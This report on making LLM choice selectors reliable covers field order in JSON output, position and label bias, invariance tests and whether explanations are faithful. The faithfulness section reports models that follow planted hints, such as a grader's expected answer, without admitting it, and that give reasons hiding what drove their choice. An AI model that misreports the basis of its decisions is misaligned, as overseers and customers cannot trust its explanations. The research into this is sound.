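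In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), Liang, Rippe and colleagues tested two models with seven billion parameters on questions about images, using prompts that differed only in whether the answer or the explanation came first. On easy questions, Qwen2.5-VL gave the same answer in both orders 91.5% of the time. When it had to recognise that a statement contradicted an image, its answers matched in only 58.1% of cases. Its F1 score on that task, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2% with the explanation first and 52.1% with the answer first.

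In another test, the model had to match a caption to one of two images. Here the order had a different kind of effect.

| Correct image | Accuracy with explanation first | Accuracy with answer first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

The model was equally accurate on average whether it gave its answer or its explanation first. But it picked the second image about 70% of the time when it answered first, and about 42% when it explained first. The order of the output fields therefore changed the model's preference for a position in the input, which a developer who checked only average accuracy would miss.

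Putting the explanation first also caused more formatting problems in this study, which didn't use constrained decoding. Qwen2.5-VL more often wrapped its JSON in code markers or wrote that none of the options applied. Answering "none" was a parsing error only because the format had no value for it.

### Reasoning freely before the format applies

Developers can let the model finish reasoning before it writes any JSON, and apply the constraints only to the final answer. The simplest way is to make two requests, one for an answer in ordinary language and one to convert it to JSON. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single formatted answer, and worsened it in two. It uses about twice as many tokens.

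Reddy and colleagues use a similar procedure. The model first writes a draft with no format constraints, then produces the final output under constrained decoding, with the draft in its context. For a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. The draft makes the valid continuation more likely, so the software has less to block. In the shop's case, once the draft concludes "store credit, option B", nearly all the probability is on B when the constrained step begins.

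Nguyen and colleagues do both steps in one call. Their software lets the model write freely until a trigger token appears, then switches on the constraints. When the trigger was an opening brace, this sometimes cut the reasoning off midway, because models also use braces in mathematics. On grade-school maths, switching early lowered accuracy by more than 30%. They got better results when the only trigger was the token that ends the model's text. The software intercepts that token and has the model add a short JSON object, which takes 5 to 20 extra tokens.

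With Llama-3-8B and no worked examples, this method scored 77.9% on the maths problems, compared with 74.7% when a larger model extracted the answers from the same reasoning. On shuffled objects, it scored 39.2%, compared with 27.0%. The prompts came from Tam and colleagues' study and still contained mistakes, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how well the model can do.

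The schema still needs a value such as "none of these" for cases where the free reasoning ends with no suitable option. The shop should also save that reasoning, because the JSON object may not contain it.

### When the model reasons before the JSON begins

When reasoning is on, Claude Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6 models already reason before they write the object, so even a `choice` field at the start comes after that reasoning, *t*. The choice then depends on P(*c* | *x*, *t*) if it comes before the stated reason, and on P(*c* | *x*, *t*, *r*) if it comes after. If *t* has already determined the choice, the two probabilities are almost the same.

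Tests on older models support this. When Lee and colleagues turned on reasoning in the six open models, asking for a format changed each model's average accuracy on each task by −3 to +4 points, except for one gain of 8. Qwen3-8B was the only model in Devasier's comparison that reasoned beforehand, and the only one that did slightly worse with the justification first. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. Its accuracy in JSON was 91.0% without extended reasoning and 94.7% with it, compared with 96.2% in free text, but neither JSON score was statistically significantly different from the free-text score.

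Field order still matters for models that don't reason before answering, such as small models on a company's own computers and GPT-6 Sol or Luna with the effort set to "none". When a decision takes several steps, such a model should write its reason before its choice. The developer also has to make sure the provider keeps that order, since Anthropic moves required fields ahead of optional ones.

Putting `choice` first also protects the decision from small changes in wording less in a reasoning model than in other models, because a reasoning model writes its reasoning before either field.

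## How far does the choice depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options?

A selector that chooses store credit on every run can switch to refusal on every run when the options are reordered. Repeating the request doesn't reveal this problem, because every repetition uses the same order. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, found this pattern in decision models, which return a probability for each listed option without writing any text. They sent 1,700 exam questions eight times each to one such model, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, and it chose the same option all eight times on every question. When they reordered the options between requests, it did so on only 63.7%.

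GPT-6 Luna, the model that OpenAI's Decisions API uses, is also sensitive to the order of the options. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng et al., 2026) reports that the model gives the same answer when a request is repeated, but that shuffling the options once changed an average of 13.2% of its answers across five sets of questions.

### The order-invariance test

To measure this, a developer can run each case with the options in every possible order and count the cases in which the selector always picks the same one. Three options have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so

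Invariance score = (cases with the same option in all six orders) / (all cases)

The letters usually stay in place when the options are reordered, so the software has to translate each letter back into its option before comparing choices. If store credit moves from B to A, a selector that changes its answer from B to A has still chosen store credit.

Suppose that, for the customer who wrote "I bought it about two months ago", the model's logits based on content alone are 2.0 for store credit, 1.8 for refusal and 0 for a refund, and that listing an option first adds 0.5 to its logit.

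| First on the list | Refund | Credit | Refusal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund (two orders) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Credit |
| Credit (two orders) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | Credit |
| Refusal (two orders) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | Refusal |

This case fails the test because two of the six orders lead to refusal. The 34-day-old purchase, with logits of 4 for credit and 2 for the runner-up, passes because an advantage of 0.5 can't close a gap of 2.

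Ordinary sampling also lowers the score, so the developer needs a second test that repeats one order six times. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence about the effect of order.

Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so most researchers test only a sample of them. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), which tests models on questions about videos, covers all six orders for questions with three options but only ten for those with four or five. Other studies use a single shuffle. Testing more orders gives a model more chances to change its answer, so the percentages of changed answers in these studies aren't comparable.

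### Results for current models

Song and colleagues asked each question eight times with the options in a fixed order and eight times with the order varied. Jev, a commercial decision model, made the same choice all eight times on about 84% of questions when the order was fixed and about 58% when it varied. Order mattered much less for six general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reordering added only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points to the share of questions on which their choice changed. But their choices already varied when the order was fixed. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, made the same choice all eight times on 82.0% of questions.

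Most of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, GPT-6.1 Sol went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52. Its score rose by only six questions out of 1,700, although 170 of its choices changed. Some of those changes were probably due to ordinary sampling.

These were difficult exam questions, and order matters less for simple decisions. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options through every position, and the open model Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on one of 106 sentiment questions and none of 58 support tickets. Each item had three options, as in the refund case.

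Huang and colleagues found that the order of the options matters more when the choice is harder. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B about each option separately, to get a measure of certainty that the order couldn't affect. With 20 options, shuffling the list changed 7% of answers when the model was almost certain of its best option, and more than a third when it gave that option less than 80%. On one set of customer requests to a bank, the share of answers changed by shuffling also rose with the number of options, from 4.7% with two to 17.0% with 20.

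When the model saw the whole list, the probability it reported averaged between 93% and 99.5% for both the certain and the uncertain questions, so it did little to identify the choices that depended on the order of the options. A shop that sends only low-probability decisions to an employee would miss many of those choices.

Researchers have studied position bias most in judges that compare two answers and name the better one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning switched off. They measured position bias as

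Bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

after showing every pair in both orders. Qwen3 8B had a bias of 0.192, so it favoured one position about 69% of the time, although its repeatability score was 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.004. A low figure doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, since a judge that sometimes favours the first position and sometimes the second can still score zero.

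The same model can be nearly unbiased on one task and heavily biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of just 0.041 in that study. But when it compared article summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which shuffled the options on every run, a GPT model picked the second of two options 61.8% of the time on one group of questions and 49.9% on another. A shop therefore has to run the test on its own cases.

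An option's position has a large effect on the choice when several options are equally good. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models five interchangeable tools for each job, such as five weather services, and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. Models tended to favour one tool wherever it appeared in the list or, if no tool stood out, to favour a position. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the strongest position bias. Spreading its choices evenly over the five positions would have meant moving about half of them.

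### Position or label?

A model may prefer the first option because of its position or because it is labelled A. To tell which, a developer can keep the options in the same order and reverse the letters, so that the last option is labelled A. If the model now prefers the last option, it has a label bias; if it still prefers the first, it has a position bias.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues traced most of the bias in multiple-choice answers to the label tokens. Newer results are mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which used lists of up to 160 options, models favoured early options even when the numbering ran backwards, which suggests that the bias came from position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) finds mainly position bias on legal questions, with a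 smaller effect from the labels.

Removing option letters may not reduce the effect of option order. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models that wrote quiz questions put the correct answer first more often without option letters than with them. This is only indirect evidence about selectors, because the models were writing questions rather than answering them.

### Wording, formatting and length

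Sclar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model's results can depend heavily on prompt formatting that leaves the meaning unchanged. Recent models used as judges are still sensitive to such details. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried three versions of a prompt that differed in wording and output format, and the ranking of their twelve judges changed. Biskupski and Kleber compared five types of judge prompt and found that the best one depended heavily on the model, so a developer who changes models can't assume that the old prompt is still the best.

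The invariance test also works for wording. The developer writes several versions of a request with the same meaning and counts how often they all lead to the same choice. This takes more care than reordering a list, because a person has to check that the versions are equivalent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes maths questions with equivalent meanings in which a word such as "more" or "less" pushed the answer towards that word.

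The descriptions of the options also affect the choice. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits to a tool's description alone made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. Blankenstein and colleagues examined seven features of their tools, including description length and promotional language, and found that the best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the description matched the user's request in meaning.

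Evidence conflicts on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In PRIMEAPE, ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. This difference may be partly because PRIMEAPE included several small, older models, covered seven languages and compared the judges with human preferences. The shop can avoid this possible bias by giving its three options descriptions of similar length.

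### Which prompt features help?

**Decision rules** should help most when they settle close cases, since those are the ones that reordering changes. The shop could add "Treat 'about two months' as 60 days", which would make store credit the only right answer. None of these studies measured order dependence with and without such a rule, but the finding that ambiguous requests make models less consistent gives the idea some support.

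A tie-break determines which rule the selector follows when more than one applies. Under the shop's faulty rules, a purchase exactly 30 days old qualifies for both a refund and store credit. "If several rules apply, use the one with the lowest number" gives a refund whatever order the rules are listed in, whereas "Choose the first suitable option" would make the result depend on that order again. This report has no direct evidence on how reliably models follow a written tie-break. Blankenstein and colleagues handled ties outside the prompt: a model filtered the tools, and one of the suitable ones was then drawn at random. That reduced the bias, but a shop that wants repeatable decisions should replace the random draw with a fixed rule in code.

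**Neutral labels** such as A, B and C prevent an option's name from conflicting with its definition. Song and colleagues cite work in which open decision models followed an option's label instead of its written definition. Letters and numbers seem to work about equally well. In *MORABLES* (2025), which tests models on the morals of fables, Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with letters than with numbers, Llama 3.3 did slightly worse, and GPT-4o did about the same.

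**Examples** in the prompt can make position bias worse. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of general-knowledge questions with the correct answer in each of four positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
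|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The examples may have favoured certain letters, so a developer who includes examples should spread the right answers evenly over the positions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2's built-in thinking mode reduced it further. But GPT-5.2's gap was still 20.8 points in Chinese with step-by-step reasoning, so a shop whose customers use several languages should test each language.

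**An explicit output requirement** has the largest measured effect, though mostly on the content that accompanies the choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as choosing a flat for a group with incomplete preferences. The model had to decide whether to act, ask about a preference, ask about the goal, or propose relaxing a constraint, and to supply the action, question or proposed change. An answer counted as "fully correct" only if the decision was right and a fixed program accepted what the model supplied.

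The researchers then added a detailed JSON requirement that listed the permitted decisions, the field names and what each answer had to contain.

| Model | Right decision, before and after | Fully correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1%, 95.8% | 50.8%, 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6%, 94.6% | 50.8%, 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7%, 90.6% | 32.2%, 87.1% |

With revised prompts, Gemini's fully correct score rose by 45 percentage points, but its decisions improved by only 3.7 points. Most of the gain came from telling the model what the checking program expected. The original prompts hadn't consistently specified the required action field. With those prompts, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to relax a constraint in all 720 tasks that called for it, but every answer failed because that field was missing or empty.

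The requirement also raised GPT-6 Astra's decision accuracy from 86.2% to 99.2% on a separate set of tasks, although nearly all of its answers had been readable without it. The field descriptions may have guided the model towards the right decision, so the gain can't be credited to JSON syntax alone. In the refund selector, it may therefore help to describe `rule_id` as "the rule whose range of days contains the age of the purchase" instead of just naming the field.

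None of these studies tested an instruction to be deterministic. The closest evidence concerns telling a model to ignore the order of the options, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for judges. According to Song and colleagues, Zheng's team still found bias after giving such instructions. GYROval likewise reports that telling a model the options are in random order doesn't eliminate the bias. We have little reason to expect more from an instruction to be deterministic, which doesn't refer to order.

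### Averaging over orders

Developers can cancel much of the bias by running a case in several orders and combining the results. A common method rotates the list so that each of the *K* options takes every position once. If *P<sub>s</sub>*(*o*) is the probability of option *o* in rotation *s*, its average score is

*S*(*o*) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> log *P<sub>s</sub>*(*o*)

and the option with the highest score wins. For the customer who bought something "about two months ago", each option comes first once and gains 0.5 once, which adds about 0.17 to each average. Store credit stays 0.2 ahead of refusal, as it was on content alone.

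Averaging over rotations fully removes the effect of order only if each position gives the same advantage to any option placed there. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of GPT-6 Luna's answers that changed after a shuffle from 13.2% to 6.6%. The neighbouring options also matter. When the researchers shuffled only the 17 least likely of 20 options and left the top three in place, 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed.

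With three options, the shop can average over all six orders, using six requests per decision. The original order then has no effect if the model repeats its answers exactly. For longer lists, Huang and colleagues propose Runoff, which scores each option separately, keeps the best few, and averages over rotations of those. On the open models they tested, shuffling the options changed none of Runoff's answers. With 20 options on Qwen3-8B, Runoff took 77 milliseconds per question, while averaging over all the rotations took 308. Runoff was less accurate on reasoning questions, where it sometimes dropped the right option in the first round.

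If a model doesn't return probabilities, the shop can instead ask it the same question with the options in different orders and take the most common answer. In Song and colleagues' study, voting this way over eight orders raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 5.6 for the less stable GLM-5.3-Flash. The shop could also accept a decision only when the model makes the same choice in all six orders, and send the rest to an employee. This catches choices that depend on the order, but not errors that the model makes in every order. Of the questions that GPT-6.1 Sol answered the same way in all eight orders, it got 21.5% wrong.

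### Sorting by a fixed rule

Sorting the options before every request takes less computation and gives the model the same list whatever order the database returns. If the model is repeatable, the selector as a whole then scores 100% on the invariance test. But the first option on the sorted list still gains 0.5 from its position, now for every customer.

In alphabetical order, the shop's options are "Full refund", "Refusal" and "Store credit". For the customer with the vague date, their logits are 0.5, 1.8 and 2.0, so the shop gives store credit. If someone renames "Refusal" to "Declined", that option moves to the top of the list, its logit rises to 2.3, and the shop refuses every such customer, although its rules haven't changed.

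Huang and colleagues tested how a fixed order affects accuracy. They ranked the shortlisted options by the model's separate scores and showed the model only that list. Shuffling the original options then changed no answers, and accuracy averaged 67.3%. When they instead rotated the shortlist and averaged the results, shuffling still changed no answers, but accuracy rose to 69.0%. They think the single list did worse because the model's position bias always favoured the top option.

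Running the invariance test on the finished selector won't reveal this bias, because the sorting step always puts the options in the same order before they reach the model. The test has to bypass the sorting and send all six orders to the model.

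## Do the reasons a model gives match what drove its choice?

A selector can return the same choice on every run, even when the options are rearranged, and still give a false reason for it. Suppose the refund selector returns B for the 34-day-old order with the justification "The order is 34 days old, and R2 covers days 31 to 60." This justification is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is consistent if it fits the choice, which it does because R2 leads to B. It is faithful only if the order's age determined the choice.

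A reader can judge plausibility from the sentence alone, and a program can check part of the consistency by comparing `rule_id` with `choice`. To test faithfulness, the shop needs counterfactuals, which are copies of the request with one or more facts changed. If the age decided the case, the selector should respond like this:

| Change to the request | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 25 days | A |
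| Age changed to 40 days | B |
| Age changed to 65 days | C |
| Customer's name changed | B |

If the selector still returns B for the 25-day-old order, or switches when the name changes, its reason doesn't match its behaviour. The shop has to repeat each version several times, because a hosted model's choice can also change by chance. Even if the selector passes, its reason may be incomplete. It might also refuse rude customers, for example, which none of these four changes would test.

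### When the reason fits the choice

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator to test whether models' moves matched their stated decisions. When models had to label their decision before returning a move as JSON, the label and move differed only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program extracted Haiku's decision from its free text instead, the mismatch rate was 26.4%, largely because the program picked up moves that Haiku had mentioned and rejected.

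But the decisions didn't always follow from the reasoning. In a second test, the model also had to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, and the rule for choosing a move. In one case Haiku wrote 42% and 16.7%, and restated that it should raise if the first number was more than five points above the second. It then called instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Such breaches made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. In 99.5% of Haiku's breaches, its move was more cautious than the rule it had written down. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the breaches from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

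A refund selector makes the same kind of error if it cites rule R2 but returns C, which R2 doesn't support. A program can catch that mismatch. But if the selector bases its choice on the customer's tone and then cites whichever rule fits, the reason it gives is false even though it is always consistent with the choice.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) looked for mismatches between the reasons models give and what drove their choices. It tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each in a version with more reasoning and one with less. The models chose between two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each answer had to give the choice and the attribute that mattered most, as in "A. Safety."

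Nobody can observe the real reason directly, so the researchers inferred it from each model's choices on 400 other problems. Let *d<sub>f</sub>* be option A's level on attribute *f* minus option B's, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. If *p* is the probability of choosing A, their statistical model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *β<sub>f</sub>* *d<sub>f</sub>*

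Each weight *β<sub>f</sub>* measures how strongly its attribute affects the choice. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 0.3 for durability and 1 for safety, and *β*<sub>0</sub> is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety. The contributions are 2, 0.6 and −1, which add up to 1.6 and give A a probability of 83%. Efficacy contributes most, so the answer "A. Durability." would count as a mismatch.

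On new problems, the statistical model predicted 80.4% of the choices, but its main attribute matched the one the language model named only 61.0% of the time. Guessing among the attributes on which the chosen option is better would match at least a third of the time, so the named attributes carried some information. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software with little reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning. The language models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

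Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model, which got a fifth of the choices wrong. Even so, a short label that names a relevant factor is weak evidence that this factor decided the case.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can plant a reason themselves instead of having to infer it. For example, the shop could add the line "A colleague thinks this customer should be refused" to a request. If the choice then changes from B to C and the justification mentions only the order's age, the justification has left out what changed the decision.

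Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these influenced the models' answers but went unmentioned in their step-by-step explanations. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

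Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six types of hint pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. The measure is

Faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

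Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint 69.7% of the time overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the type of hint.

| Hint | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
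| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal, since the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a second method that accepted any matching keyword and sent only unclear cases to a panel of judges. A keyword match can count reasoning that mentions the professor but doesn't acknowledge relying on the professor's opinion.

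Models mentioned the hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. Young found keywords in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that many answers were too short to mention anything else, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the model recognised the hint.

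A hint test covers only the influences that researchers think to plant. It also produces fewer cases as models become less susceptible to hints, though in Young's study hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any explanation in words has to leave things out, so an omitted hint may show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. They tested three small models, took the cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint, and replaced that reasoning with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and up to 60% in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

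They also generated 128 explanations per question and calculated how often a set of *k* explanations would include at least one that mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% with sets of 16, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Larger sets made little difference for hints in the question's data or in visual markers.

This measure overstates how often a single explanation mentions the hint. If each explanation independently has a 10% chance of mentioning it, a set of 16 includes at least one mention 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup> = 81% of the time, but a customer who complains gets only one explanation. The first result has a similar limit, because a model can invent an argument for the hinted answer and then rely on it. Zaman and Srivastava show that not all such reasoning is irrelevant, but an auditor who needs to know about the hint still can't learn about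 it from that reasoning.

### Asking what would change the decision

The shop could ask the selector what would have to be different for this customer to get a full refund. The right answer is that the order would have to be at most 30 days old. The shop can test any answer by sending the changed case as a new request, without the earlier conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, based on two to four facts. The researchers collected a prediction for every combination of facts in each dataset, so they knew exactly where each model's decision changed. They then asked each model to edit a case so that its prediction would flip, and enforced a JSON schema for the output.

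An edit is valid if it really changes the prediction. It is minimal if no smaller edit would do so. If *x* is the original case, *x′* the model's edit and *x*\* the closest case with the opposite prediction, then

Excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x′*) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

where *d* measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose orders can be up to 100 days old and the selector proposes an age of 2 days. It would give a refund at that age, so the edit is valid, but the excess distance is 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28, because an age of 30 days would have been enough. If it proposes 33 days, the edit is small but invalid, since the customer would still get store credit.

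Models made some edits that were too large and others that were invalid. When the prompt didn't ask for a small edit, o3's edits were valid every time, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 to 0.50, depending on the dataset. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, average validity across the models fell from 97.1% to 36.3% on the income questions. Across all datasets, 14.9% of the edits matched the smallest valid one.

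The refund selector has an easier task than these models, which had no written rule and had to predict their own behaviour, because its prompt contains the 30-day limit. But a selector that has to interpret "about two months ago" has no written rule for that and would also have to predict its own behaviour. The shop should therefore run the reworded request before telling a customer that different wording would have changed the decision.

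*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answer. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear relationship between success and a model's ability, but they tested no models as small as the smallest of these and required the edit to be minimal.

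When Kalyvas and colleagues also told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. These explanations looked better to people, but the edits reversed the model's answer less often, so they explained its choice less accurately.

Success at this task is limited evidence of self-knowledge. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review would change almost any classifier's answer, so a model can produce that edit without using information specific to its own decisions.

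### Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the selector returns B for the 34-day-old order without explanation, an observer who doesn't know the shop's rules may expect B for a 25-day-old order too. If the output includes the justification that R2 covers days 31 to 60, the observer would probably expect a different choice, and the explanation has helped if the selector then returns A.

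Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on yes-or-no decisions from seven datasets. The tasks included predicting diabetes, predicting whether an employee would leave, and choosing whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Each model gave an answer and an explanation for one case, then answered a similar case in which usually no more than two facts differed. The researchers used 1,000 such pairs from each dataset. Except in the crash dilemmas, the similar cases came from real data, which avoided the incoherent patient descriptions that artificial edits can produce.

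Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors. Each saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and predicted the second answer. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If *a*<sub>0</sub> is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and *a*<sub>1</sub> their accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>0</sub>)

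Suppose the predictors' accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86 when they see the explanations. The explanations added 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, zero means they didn't help, and a negative value means they lowered accuracy.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the crash dilemmas. Larger Qwen 3 models gave better explanations of their choices than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

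Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached a gain of at most 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness wasn't the main limit.

Any sensible remark about a patient might help a predictor, so for comparison the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

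| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage could come from seeing their own earlier reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had an advantage too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The table also shows that the advantage is small, since another model's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, even though that model was given only the case and the answer.

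An explanation is **highly misleading** if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one crash dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, that principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Both choices fit a preference for saving women, which the explanation didn't mention. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

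Cases like this were not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the second person had a different education or occupation, but not if the person's sex, race or age differed. The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated facts and are seldom covering up a social bias.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations by older models such as GPT-4 helped both people and other models. Explanations written after the answer worked about as well as step-by-step reasoning written before it. They raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 31.5 points and a stronger judge's by 15.6, compared with 30.2 and 14.9 for step-by-step reasoning. Part of the gain may have come from judges being more willing to guess, since the weaker judge's accuracy without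 explanations was below 50% on yes-or-no questions.

A shop that applied this method to its selector would have to choose the cases carefully, because a predictor that knows the three refund rules can work out most decisions without an explanation. If its accuracy is already 99%, an improvement of half a percentage point counts as a 50% gain, and a few lucky guesses could produce that. The predictor must also predict the selector's choice, not the correct one. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a sample prompt with a warning to the predictor not to assume that the model will be right. The most informative cases would be those that require judgement, such as requests with vague purchase dates.

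### Two readings of the evidence

Optimists and sceptics disagree more about what an explanation has to achieve than about these results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues hold that explanations are useful if they improve predictions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sets a higher standard. It accepts that a fluent reason can help people summarise a pattern or form a hypothesis, but argues that writing one is not the same as identifying the source of a decision.

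| Finding | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
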